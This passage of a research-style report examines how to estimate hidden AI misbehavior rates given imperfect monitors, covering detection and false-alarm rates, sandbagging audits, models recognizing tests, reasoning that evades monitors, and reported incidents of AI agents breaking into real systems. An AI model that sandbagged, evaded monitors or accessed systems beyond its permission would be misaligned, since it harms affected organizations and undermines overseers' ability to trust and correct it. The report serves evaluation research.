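They calculated that if a gate with these detection rates failed 10% of conversations, the true share of bad conversations would be between 29% and 56%, assuming a false-alarm rate between 0% and 5%. They describe this as an illustration, partly because nobody had measured the false-alarm rate. Their detection rate is also the share of kinds of problem that the gate catches, while the formula needs the share of bad conversations that it fails. The gate has several chances to catch a recurring problem, so its detection rate per conversation is probably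 lower and the correction should be larger.

Even this rough correction was impossible for the batch in which the gate marked no conversations as failing. The gate had caught none of the confirmed defects, so its detection rate could be anywhere from zero to about 14%. Because that range includes zero, the correction can't put an upper bound on the true rate.

The grading model's notes never reached the gate, but they are a better basis for an estimate than its scores. The scores covered only intent, brand voice and personalization, and half of the 30 recurring problems that reviewers eventually confirmed didn't fit any of these categories. Of 114 notes about faulty order confirmations or shopping carts, the grader filed 113 under brand voice. The share of conversations with a suspected-bug note would be a usable value of *a* if someone measured how often those notes are right and how many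 bad conversations they miss.

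## Where does a monitor's detection rate come from, and does it carry over?

To test a monitor, researchers need episodes already known to contain a violation or not. They can get these in four ways: have people read episodes and label the bad ones, plant something for the monitor to find, train a model to misbehave in a known way, or use tasks where cheating leaves evidence outside the transcript. Each method gives the monitor's detection rate on the test episodes, which may differ from its rate on the real misbehavior that the evaluation is meant to count.

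### Labels from people

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, tested eight language models as monitors for ordinary reasoning mistakes. Three leading models each answered 79 very hard physics questions in numbered steps, producing 237 solutions. Physicists read 174 of them and marked the first false step, if there was one. Separately, two language models labeled all 237 by debating each other. The lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. By the final labels, 107 solutions contained a real mistake.

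Each monitor then judged whether each solution contained a mistake, without seeing the correct answer to the question:

| Monitor | Detection rate (r) | False-alarm rate (f) | r − f |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.2% | 92.2% | 5.0 points |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.6% | 62.0% | 5.6 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 34.3% | 26.4% | 7.9 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.8% | 45.7% | 19.1 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.6% | 16.3% | 26.3 points |
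| Kimi K3 | 38.9% | 10.1% | 28.8 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.9% | 17.8% | 59.1 points |
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.6% | 3.9% | 68.7 points |

The monitor with the highest detection rate is nearly useless because it flagged almost everything. Its detection rate (r) is only 5 points above its false positive rate (f), so the Rogan–Gladen correction, which divides by r − f, would make any error in its observed rate 20 times as large. The error would grow by a factor of only about 1.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

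Errors in the labels make these rates less accurate. In 79% of the cases that both had labeled, the physicists and the debating models agreed on whether the solution contained a mistake. If a monitor finds a real mistake that the labelers missed, the test counts it as a false alarm.

Mistakes were also common in this set (45% of solutions), while serious misbehavior by AI systems is usually rare. If 1% of episodes are bad, people who label 1,000 random episodes will find about 10 bad ones. A monitor that catches 5 of those 10 could have a true detection rate anywhere from 19% to 81%. To find 100 bad episodes, people would have to read about 10,000, so researchers often create bad episodes instead.

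### Planted cues

Many monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. To test such a monitor, researchers can add a cue to the prompt, such as a note suggesting a particular answer, and check whether the monitor detects the cue's influence in the reasoning. They know which prompts contain the cue, so they don't need to label anything by hand. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed such tests in 2025, and other researchers have since built on them.

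The researchers plant the cue but don't control whether the model acts on it. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that a model that gives the suggested answer might have given it without the cue.

Suppose a cue suggests a wrong answer to each of 100 questions. The model gives the suggested answer to 50 of them, but it would have given 20 of those answers without the cue, so the cue changed 30 answers. The monitor detects the cue's influence in 27 of those 30. Dividing 27 by 50 gives a detection rate of 54%, but the monitor caught 90% of the cases in which the cue changed the answer. If the monitor later flags 2% of episodes and never flags a clean one, dividing by 54% gives an estimated true rate of 3.7%, while dividing by 90% gives 2.2%.

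Running each question without the cue shows roughly how many answers the cue changed, but not always which ones. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) leaves out tests in which the cue changed the model's output less than 5% of the time. But in a test where the cue changed 6% of the answers, many of the answers that match the cue could still match by coincidence.

Unlike coincidences, which make the detection rate look too low, easy cues make it look too high. Researchers choose the cue and usually tell the monitor what kind of influence to look for, but real misbehavior can have causes that nobody has thought of. Yeadon and colleagues used naturally occurring mistakes partly because an inserted flaw may not resemble the mistakes that models make.

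### Models trained to misbehave

Researchers can also train a model to misbehave and see whether investigators notice. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) did this with sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test.

One team prepared five models and trained two of them to sandbag, meaning they did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. With the password, each of the two had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test, which proved that it was hiding an ability rather than lacking one. The other three models were harmless, but the team could give them odd habits that might look suspicious. A second team had to find the sandbagging models without knowing how many there were.

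After 160 hours, the second team had classified one of the five models correctly. It caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless models as sandbaggers. The team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly. Guessing at random would have got two or three right on average.

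In the first phase, the team caught one of two guilty models, a detection rate of 50%, and its false-alarm rate was 100%. The correction can't use those numbers, because the team accused harmless models more often than guilty ones. One catch out of two is also consistent with any detection rate from about 1% to 99%. Taylor and colleagues say their sample, ten models including a practice round, is too small to estimate detection rates.

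This design lets the researchers know for certain which models are sandbagging, but the result may not apply to models that learn to sandbag by accident. The trained models did not have to reason about whether to do badly, so their chains of thought contained no plan for the investigators to find. A model that planned its sandbagging might be easier to catch, or harder if it adapted to the investigation.

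The study also measures the share of guilty models that investigators catch. But to correct a count of bad episodes, a developer needs the share of bad episodes that a monitor flags. If a model misbehaves in 200 episodes and a monitor flags 3 of them, investigators may correctly conclude that the model is guilty even though the monitor's detection rate is only 1.5%.

### Tasks with an answer key

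Some tasks leave independent evidence that something went wrong. If a model gets a physics problem wrong, the answer key shows that there is a mistake somewhere, even if nobody can find it. The IRS uses bank and employer reports in the same way to check tax returns.

Yeadon and colleagues collected 107 flawed solutions, 83 with a wrong final answer and 24 with the right answer but a mistake in the reasoning. They compare the second group to reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing the task properly.

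When the monitors were rerun with access to the correct answers, their average detection rate rose from about 65% to 95% on solutions with wrong answers. On solutions with right answers but flawed reasoning, it fell from about 52% to 44%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The monitors had mostly improved at noticing wrong answers, not at checking the reasoning.

The detection rate with the answer key was 84% averaged over both groups, but that average depends on 78% of the flawed solutions having a wrong answer. If only 20% of real misbehavior left such evidence, the same monitors would catch about 54% of it (20% × 95% + 80% × 44%). Correcting the observed rate with 84% would then understate the true rate by about a third.

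Answer keys can also contain mistakes. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions from the benchmark they used and judged that the official answers to 16 of them were wrong or made no physical sense. They corrected these answers before testing the monitors. When they instead used a key with the same wrong answer as the solution, the share of flawed solutions the monitors flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the correct key.

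### When a model recognizes a test

A corrected rate from an evaluation describes how the model behaves in that evaluation. If the model can tell it is being tested and behaves differently as a result, the corrected rate will be wrong for ordinary use even if r and f are exactly right.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how recognizable tests are by comparing GPT-5.2's behavior in real ChatGPT conversations with its behavior in several existing tests. These included the scheming tests that OpenAI and Apollo Research introduced in 2025, which look for signs that a model is secretly pursuing its own goals.

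| Share of GPT-5.2 episodes in which | Real conversations | 2025 scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second copy of GPT-5.2 classified the episode as a test | 5.38% | 99.99% | 100% |
| The model's reasoning stated that it was in a test of its alignment | 0.018% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| The model reasoned about how it was being overseen or graded | 0.12% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

The first row shows that tests are easy to recognize, but not that the model recognized them while working, because the researchers gave the second copy the whole transcript and asked it directly whether it was a test. The second copy seemed to judge mostly by format, such as exam-style questions. Ordinary tests of ability were just as recognizable, at 98.9% to 100%.

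The second row is better evidence about what the model was thinking during the test. Its figure may still be too low, because a model could suspect a test without writing that down, and the monitor that read the reasoning may have missed some statements. Scheming tests produced such statements about 1,500 times as often as real conversations.

Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the model does. OpenAI has reported that awareness of evaluations has influenced the results of some alignment tests. For example, suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of episodes when it doesn't suspect a test and in 1% when it does. If it suspects a test in 26.8% of evaluation episodes, its true rate in the evaluation is about 3.2%, and even a perfect monitor would detect only that rate. If it suspects a test in 61.9% of them, the true rate is about 2.1%. In ordinary use, where it would rarely suspect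 a test, the rate would be close to 4%.

### Evaluations built from real conversations

Williams and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by building an evaluation from real use. They took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A language model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After the new model's release, they applied the same grader to real conversations to see how well the evaluation had forecast the model's behavior.

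The new evaluation was much harder to recognize as a test. The second copy of GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of the simulated conversations as tests, nearly the same share as for real conversations. Forecasts were mostly within a factor of two to five of the rates measured after release. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the measured rate was 35.2. The researchers attributed most of this 21-fold error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

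Conversations with an agent that uses tools are harder to simulate, because the results of its actions depend on things like the state of a company's files. For coding tasks, the researchers used another model to imitate the tools, then asked a judge to tell real and simulated versions of the same task apart. At first, the judge picked the simulated version as real 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the imitating model more information, such as a copy of the code, that rose to 49.5%, about what random guessing would produce. Anthropic uses a similar measure, called the realism win rate, for its automated audits.

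Even a realistic evaluation doesn't show how much misbehavior the grader misses. The same grader produced the forecasts and the rates measured after release, so both can contain the same error. If it catches only half of the cases where a model lies about using a tool, both figures will be half the true rate and the forecast will look accurate. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the rates come from graders that OpenAI has validated but that may be imperfect.

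Before analyzing the results for GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misbehavior would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies. A behavior that common would probably appear at least 10 times in their sample of about 700,000 replies, and they made the strong assumption that the audit would detect any new behavior that appeared that often. The audit found nothing new. If it detects only half of the cases and needs 10 detected cases to identify a new behavior, the threshold doubles to about 0.006%.

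The main evidence for this assumption is that the audit would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. Williams and colleagues call this evidence limited because it covers a single, relatively common behavior.

Real conversations could also provide labeled episodes for measuring the grader's detection rate, but finding rare behavior in them takes a lot of reading. At 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies, people would have to read about 284,000 random replies to find 100 cases of calculator hacking. Reading only the replies that the grader flagged would take much less work, but people wouldn't see the cases it missed.

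Companies sometimes publish a count with only an informal guess at the detection rate. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 monitor about 1,600 transcripts in which AI agents did alignment research. The monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of them, or 2.4%. Anthropic was "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor had caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's attempts to misbehave still tend to show up in its reasoning. If "most" means more than half, and none of the 39 was a false alarm, the true rate is between 2.4% and 4.9%.

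### When training changes the detection rate

Developers often measure misbehavior, train the model to reduce it and measure again. Suppose a monitor with no false alarms flags 2% of episodes before training and 0.2% afterward. The drop could mean that training eliminated 90% of the misbehavior, or that much of the remaining misbehavior has become harder to find:

| Per 10,000 episodes | Before training | After, if misbehavior fell by 90% | After, if detection also got worse |
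|---|---|---|---|
| True violation rate (p) | 4% | 0.4% | 2% |
| Detection rate (r) | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Bad episodes | 400 | 40 | 200 |
| Flagged | 200 | 20 | 20 |
| Missed | 200 | 20 | 180 |

In the last column, the number of bad episodes the monitor misses has barely changed, but a developer who reused the original 50% detection rate would still report a true rate of 0.4%.

A monitor's detection rate can drop even if the monitor stays the same and the model doesn't learn to hide anything. Suppose that before training, 2% of episodes contain an obvious kind of misbehavior, which the monitor catches 90% of the time, and another 2% contain a subtle kind, which it catches 10% of the time. The average detection rate is 50%, and the monitor flags 1.8% + 0.2% = 2% of episodes. If training eliminates the obvious kind and leaves the subtle kind unchanged, the monitor flags 0.2% of episodes and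 its detection rate falls to 10%. This outcome is plausible because developers are likely to train against the misbehavior they have found.

Training can also change how much a model reveals. Yeadon and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, which found that when developers penalize a model for reasoning that a monitor flags, the model can learn to produce reasoning that evades the monitor. *Learning to Be Monitored* studies whether training can have the opposite effect and make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. Anthropic has written that improving monitoring becomes harder as models advance.

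Measuring detection repeatedly during training can reveal such changes. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* does this with a single score, the monitor's detection rate multiplied by the share of clean cases it correctly passes. The score is convenient for following a trend, but the correction needs the two rates separately. A monitor that catches 90% of bad episodes and wrongly flags 50% of clean ones gets the same score, 0.45, as one that catches 50% and wrongly flags 10%.

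The bad episodes used to measure detection have to come from the newly trained model. In the example with two kinds of misbehavior, retesting the monitor on the old model's bad episodes would give a 50% detection rate again. That wouldn't show that detection had held steady, because half of those episodes contain a kind of misbehavior that no longer occurs.

Telling the two outcomes in the table apart takes far fewer labels than measuring the new detection rate precisely. People reading 1,000 random episodes from the trained model should find about 4 bad ones if the true rate is 0.4% and about 20 if it is 2%. Chance is unlikely to hide a difference that large. But this works only if people can recognize the misbehavior that the monitor misses.

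### Breaches found months later

Two disclosures in 2026 show that AI misbehavior can go unnoticed for months. Both followed a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and gained access to the platform's systems.

Anthropic then looked for similar behavior in its own cybersecurity evaluations. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it began the review on July 23 and examined 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. By the next day, it had found three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. They involved six runs, and the earliest dated to April.

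In these evaluations, Claude had to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner. The models ran without the monitoring that Anthropic normally uses to prevent misuse. Neither of the two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached had noticed anything. US Representative Casar's office wrote in a letter to Anthropic that the first incident "went undetected for roughly three months" and that nothing in the company's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

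The incidents also suggest that models don't always behave better when they think they are in a test. Claude attacked real systems because it mostly took them to be part of the simulation. Mythos 5, one of the three models involved, correctly reasoned that one of its actions would be a real attack if the environment were real, but then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. An evaluation that a model recognizes as a test could therefore overstate or understate how often the model would do something harmful in ordinary use.

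The second disclosure concerns an OpenAI agent that broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, while researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, and dates the break-in to early on June 19, Australian time. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It retrieved public and non-public data, but Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it found no evidence of access to patient records.

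OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by August 12, about eight weeks later, after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which relays the company's account, says this review followed the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI emailed the responsible agency on September 10. The agency's staff read the message the next day and confirmed the security flaw on September 15. Australia's prime minister said an investigation would also look at why government systems had not detected the breach.

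These cases show that the routine checks missed serious misbehavior, but we can't calculate a detection rate from them. Anthropic's review found three incidents that the company had missed. Even if there were no others, catching none of the three would be consistent with a detection rate as high as 63%. The review covered only one kind of behavior and may have missed some incidents, so its rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is a minimum for that kind.

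The delays also mean that a detection rate depends on how much time has passed. Anthropic would have counted none of these breaches on July 22 and three on July 24. OpenAI's count for June would have gone up in August. When a developer compares its latest model with one it released a year ago, reviewers have had much longer to find the older model's misbehavior, so the newer model can look safer than it is.

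## Could detection-controlled estimation be run on AI evaluations?

Detection-controlled estimation (DCE) needs many cases, several inspectors who differ in skill, and some way to make the cases they receive comparable. AI evaluations can meet all three requirements, so researchers could apply the method to them with few changes, but no published study appears to have done so. Researchers have tried several related methods, mostly on other problems, and their results suggest what difficulties a study of AI misbehavior would face.

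### From tax returns to episodes

| In the tax model | In an AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| A tax return | An episode |
| An examiner | A monitor |
| What predicts a violation: income, tax rate, occupation | The AI model, the task, and the pressure on the model |
| What predicts detection: the examiner, pay grade, complexity of the return | The monitor, its access to the model's reasoning, the length of the episode |

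Pressure could mean a tight deadline, or a coding test that no honest solution can pass. A monitor normally either flags an episode or doesn't, so the all-or-nothing version of Feinstein's statistical model fits well. The probability of a flag is again the chance that the AI model misbehaved multiplied by the chance that the monitor caught it if it did.

Software can assign episodes to monitors at random, whereas the IRS sends complicated returns to specialized staff. A developer would lose this advantage if it sent only suspicious episodes to its most expensive monitor, because that monitor would then flag the largest share of its episodes regardless of its skill.

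Detection-controlled estimation also needs variables that affect detection but not behavior. The choice of monitor qualifies if the developer makes it after the episode ends, because it can't change what the AI system did. Access to the system's reasoning also qualifies, because researchers can delete the reasoning afterward from the copy that a monitor reads. *AutoMonitor-Bench* tests monitors with and without the reasoning. Episode length doesn't qualify, because a long episode is harder to check but also gives the system more chances to misbehave, much as tax returns with many forms may hide more income.

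Random assignment gives only the ratios between the monitors' detection rates. In the tax model, the absolute level of those rates comes partly from the assumed curve of the violation equation, which provides almost no information when misbehavior is rare. Suppose pressure doubles the odds that an AI model misbehaves. A rate of 0.1% without pressure would rise to 0.1998%, and a rate of 0.2% would rise to 0.3992%. The number of flags would grow by a factor of 1.998 in the first case and 1.996 in the second, and no realistic evaluation could tell these apart. The level would then depend on the assumed shape of the detection equation, or on evidence from outside the statistical model.

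False alarms are a bigger problem here than in tax auditing, because most flags can be wrong when misbehavior is rare. A monitor that wrongly flags 0.5% of 100,000 episodes will produce about 500 false alarms, and people would have to remove them before fitting the model. Otherwise, the false alarms would raise DCE's estimate of the monitor's skill at detecting misbehavior.

### How many episodes it would take

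If the true violation rate is 0.1%, about 100 of 100,000 episodes contain a violation, and monitors with an average detection rate of 50% find about 50 of them. If five monitors split the episodes equally, each finds about 10. The standard error of a count is roughly its square root, so a count of 10 has a relative standard error of about 32%.

| Design | Bad episodes per monitor | Found per monitor | Relative error |
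|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 episodes, split among five monitors | 20 | 10 | 32% |
| 1,000,000 episodes, split among five monitors | 200 | 100 | 10% |
| 100,000 episodes under pressure (5% bad), split among five monitors | 1,000 | 500 | 4% |
| 100,000 episodes, all read by every monitor | 100 | 50 | 14% |

An error of 32% is too large to tell the monitors apart. A monitor that catches 60% of bad episodes would find about 12 of its 20, and one that catches 40% would find about 8, but chance often produces a difference that large. An 80% probability of detecting the difference would require each monitor to read about 200,000 episodes, for a total of a million.

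Adding pressure makes the comparison much less work, but the comparison then measures detection of misbehavior under pressure. A model may cheat more openly on an impossible test than on an ordinary one, so the detection rate may not carry over to ordinary tasks.

### What AI developers can do that tax agencies can't

Developers can have every monitor read every episode, which is impractical with tax examiners because each audit burdens the taxpayer. In the example, the monitors with detection rates of 60% and 40% would both read the same 100 bad episodes. If they make mistakes independently, the better monitor would catch 36 that the weaker one misses, and the weaker one would catch 16 that the better one misses. That difference is enough to tell them apart with 100,000 episodes instead of a million. The number of episodes they both catch also allows a capture–recapture estimate of the total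 number of bad episodes.

OpenAI has published a comparison with a similar structure. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, the company reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees independently flag. GovAI points out that this result means little if employees notice only obvious cases. If their flags were a fair sample of all misbehavior, it would mean that the monitor misses almost nothing.

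Developers can also plant as many cases as they want. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic transcripts of attacks but, as GovAI notes, not how many of those transcripts reach a human reviewer. If a monitor flags 80% of planted attacks and later filters discard half of the flagged ones, the whole system detects 40%.

Developers can put a model in the same situation thousands of times, while a taxpayer files one return a year. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each only once, choosing the most likely word at each step. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3%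 to 17.9%.

A language model judged which answers were harmful. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, then with 10,000 attempts per request it would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests, even if the tested model never gave a harmful one. The Olmo result suggests that the judge raised at most about one false alarm per 50,000 of that model's answers, but its false-alarm rate may be different for the other models.

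A few reruns without a violation don't show that the violation rate is low. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) studies damage caused by AI agents in tasks such as correcting a contract price. The 95% interval for the damage rate extends up to 36.9% for tasks with no damage in 8 runs, and up to 20.6% for tasks with no damage in 16 runs. Reruns also cover only one situation, and *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) warns against treating repeated runs of a single task as independent trials.

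Reruns would be most useful for finding what monitors miss. Suppose a monitor flags one episode, and the model misbehaves in 20% of reruns of that situation. People who read 500 reruns would see about 100 bad episodes, including those the monitor overlooked. If the model misbehaves in 0.1% of all episodes, they would have to read about 100,000 random episodes to see as many. But reruns start from situations where the monitor caught something, so they can't reveal misbehavior in situations where the monitor never flags anything.

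### Monitors that miss the same cases

Language models that serve as monitors may be more alike than examiners at the same agency, who share training and rules. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56.

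The researchers convert such correlations into a number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are worth 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4, independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. Their average correlation was 0.39, so they were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli also tried weighting the judges by accuracy and using the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from how the judges agree and disagree. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

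Shared errors would make capture–recapture estimates too low. Suppose there are 100 bad episodes and two monitors each catch half of them:

| Correlation between the monitors' misses | Where a similar correlation occurred | Found by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent monitors | 25 | 100 |
| 0.07 | A leading model and a small open-weight model (Hossain and colleagues) | 27 | 93 |
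| 0.39 | Average of nine judges (Kohli) | 35 | 72 |
| 0.56 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 39 | 64 |

These correlations come from judging answers and sentences, so they might be higher or lower for misbehavior monitors. Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the benchmark, since a wrong answer key makes every accurate judge look wrong on the same item. Hossain and colleagues showed that changing up to 10% of the labels at random barely affects the correlation among ten weaker judges. But those judges were wrong more than a third of the time, so label mistakes matter less for them than for judges that are wrong 8% of the time.

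Choosing monitors from different companies may not help much. Among the leading models, the average correlation was 0.42 for pairs from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models. Adding five small, publicly downloadable models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel was 91.5% accurate, compared with 93.3% for the best three models, but more independent errors might be worth that loss in a study of hidden violations.

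Different types of judges may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares how language models and decision models, which are cheaper and faster, grade against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The study's data can't show whether this came from shared training, overly literal reading of the criteria, or unstated conventions among the human graders.

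The correlation may also depend on which model the monitor is checking. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that LLM judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company or family, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. If a developer's monitor is similarly lenient toward that developer's own models, those models would look safer than a competitor's. The detection equation would need a separate effect for each combination of monitor and model, which requires many more episodes.

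If every monitor reads different episodes, researchers can't detect these shared errors. If all the monitors read the same episodes, researchers can measure how much their results overlap, but not how much of the overlap comes from shared errors. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the assumption of independent errors because language models share training data and methods. Without that assumption, researchers can estimate only a range for the true rate. For example, if monitors correctly flag 0.05% of episodes and their detection rate is between 30% and 70%, the true rate is between 0.07% and 0.17%.

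Finally, training can change both the misbehavior and how easy it is to detect, so a developer can't safely combine episodes from several training rounds the way the IRS combines audits from several years. Williams and colleagues found that, in OpenAI's ChatGPT data, the rate of a typical kind of misbehavior varied more while one model was in use than from one model to the next, possibly because the system's instructions changed. Monitors would therefore need to read episodes from the same period.

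### What researchers have tried

The closest existing method to DCE is in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026), which uses several imperfect labelers to infer a hidden yes-or-no label. Like DCE, it lets the violation rate and each labeler's error rates depend on the characteristics of the case. Unlike DCE, it has every labeler read every case and allows for false alarms:

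likelihood = p × (chance of these labels if the case is bad) + (1 − p) × (chance of these labels if it is clean)

Suppose monitors A, B and C catch 60%, 40% and 50% of bad episodes, each wrongly flags 0.5% of clean ones, and 0.1% of episodes are bad. The chance that A and B flag an episode and C doesn't is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 12% for a bad episode and about 0.0025% for a clean one. An episode with this pattern is therefore about 83% likely to be bad, even though bad episodes are rare. An episode that only A flags is about 4% likely to be bad.

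Three monitors can produce eight patterns of flags, which give seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns, the violation rate and two error rates for each monitor, so the equations can be solved without human labels. A fourth monitor would give 15 numbers for nine unknowns, and the extra six could be used to test whether the monitors' errors are independent. But the 83% figure depends on A and B making false alarms independently. If the same harmless phrase sets off both, their agreement is much weaker evidence. The method's two applications are in political science, not AI safety.

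*Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) applied the Hui–Walter method, which uses two checks and two populations, to machine-learning classifiers with known error rates. On a breast cancer dataset, the intervals for the error rates all contained the correct values, but the intervals for the share of positive cases, which would matter most in a study of AI misbehavior, missed the true value in both populations.

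Another attempt used counts of real incidents. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) examined a ranking of the top ten risks for applications built on language models, published by the software security nonprofit OWASP. It compared the ranking with a large collection of incidents that a classifier had sorted into categories, and corrected the counts for the classifier's mistakes. For 16 of the 20 categories, the researchers had no direct measurement of the detection rate on AI harms, so they assumed it was roughly 1%, allowing for rates between about 0.03% and 3.6%. Ten detected incidents could therefore mean anywhere from 280 to 40,000 actual ones, before any adjustment for false alarms, so the corrected totals mostly reflect the assumption.

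*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) comes closer to the subject because it estimates how often a language model produces unsafe answers. But like the methods for a known detection rate, it combines an unreliable judge with a sample of correct labels. Estimating hidden AI misbehavior without such labels, from differences or overlap between monitors, remains a proposal.

### Forecasting rare behavior from small samples

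Separate research addresses behavior too rare to appear in a normal evaluation. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability that each test query triggers a behavior, even if the behavior never occurs in the test. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. Like the IRS's method for large corporations, theirs uses extreme value theory and extrapolates along a straight line.

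In a simplified example, the riskiest of 100 queries triggers the behavior one time in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so one time in 10,000. Written as powers of ten, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase:

| Number of queries | Probability for the riskiest query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
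| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The real method fits the line to the ten highest probabilities. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also forecast how many instructions that give a model a job and a personality would make it choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. These forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, while a simpler method was off by a factor of more than 10,000.

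Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the small probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a single request. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 from the original model and 1 in 10 from the altered one. In 500 answers, the altered model gives about 50 harmful ones, each with a weight of 1/1,000, so the estimate is 50 / 1,000 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling 500 answers from the original model would have only a 5% chance of producing a harmful one. Their estimates matched those from repeated sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

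Importance sampling is best developed for events that a computer can recognize with certainty. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimate the probability that a model will output a particular next word (or part of a word). The 2026 study covers probabilities from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes the more ambitious goal of estimating the probability of a catastrophic action without finding any input that causes it.

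All of these forecasts replace sampling with calculation, but someone still has to define the behavior and recognize it. Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of a specific harmful sentence or keyword, and Angell and colleagues used a judge. The forecasts therefore leave out whatever the judge misses. To correct for this, a developer would have to measure the judge's detection rate on the rare answers rather than the common ones.

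Forecasts of ordinary misbehavior also need to be more accurate than a simple guess. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) announced that the company had started using simulated conversations in its safety reviews. In the study behind it, Williams and colleagues found that these forecasts were no better on average than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. For behaviors whose rates changed by at least half, the forecasts were closer than that assumption in 8 of 11 cases. The researchers also note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

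### A rate relative to the best monitor

If someone ran DCE on AI episodes, the estimated violation rate would be relative to what the best monitor can detect, just as the tax estimates are relative to what the best examiners can detect. Developers have more ways than tax agencies to raise that standard.

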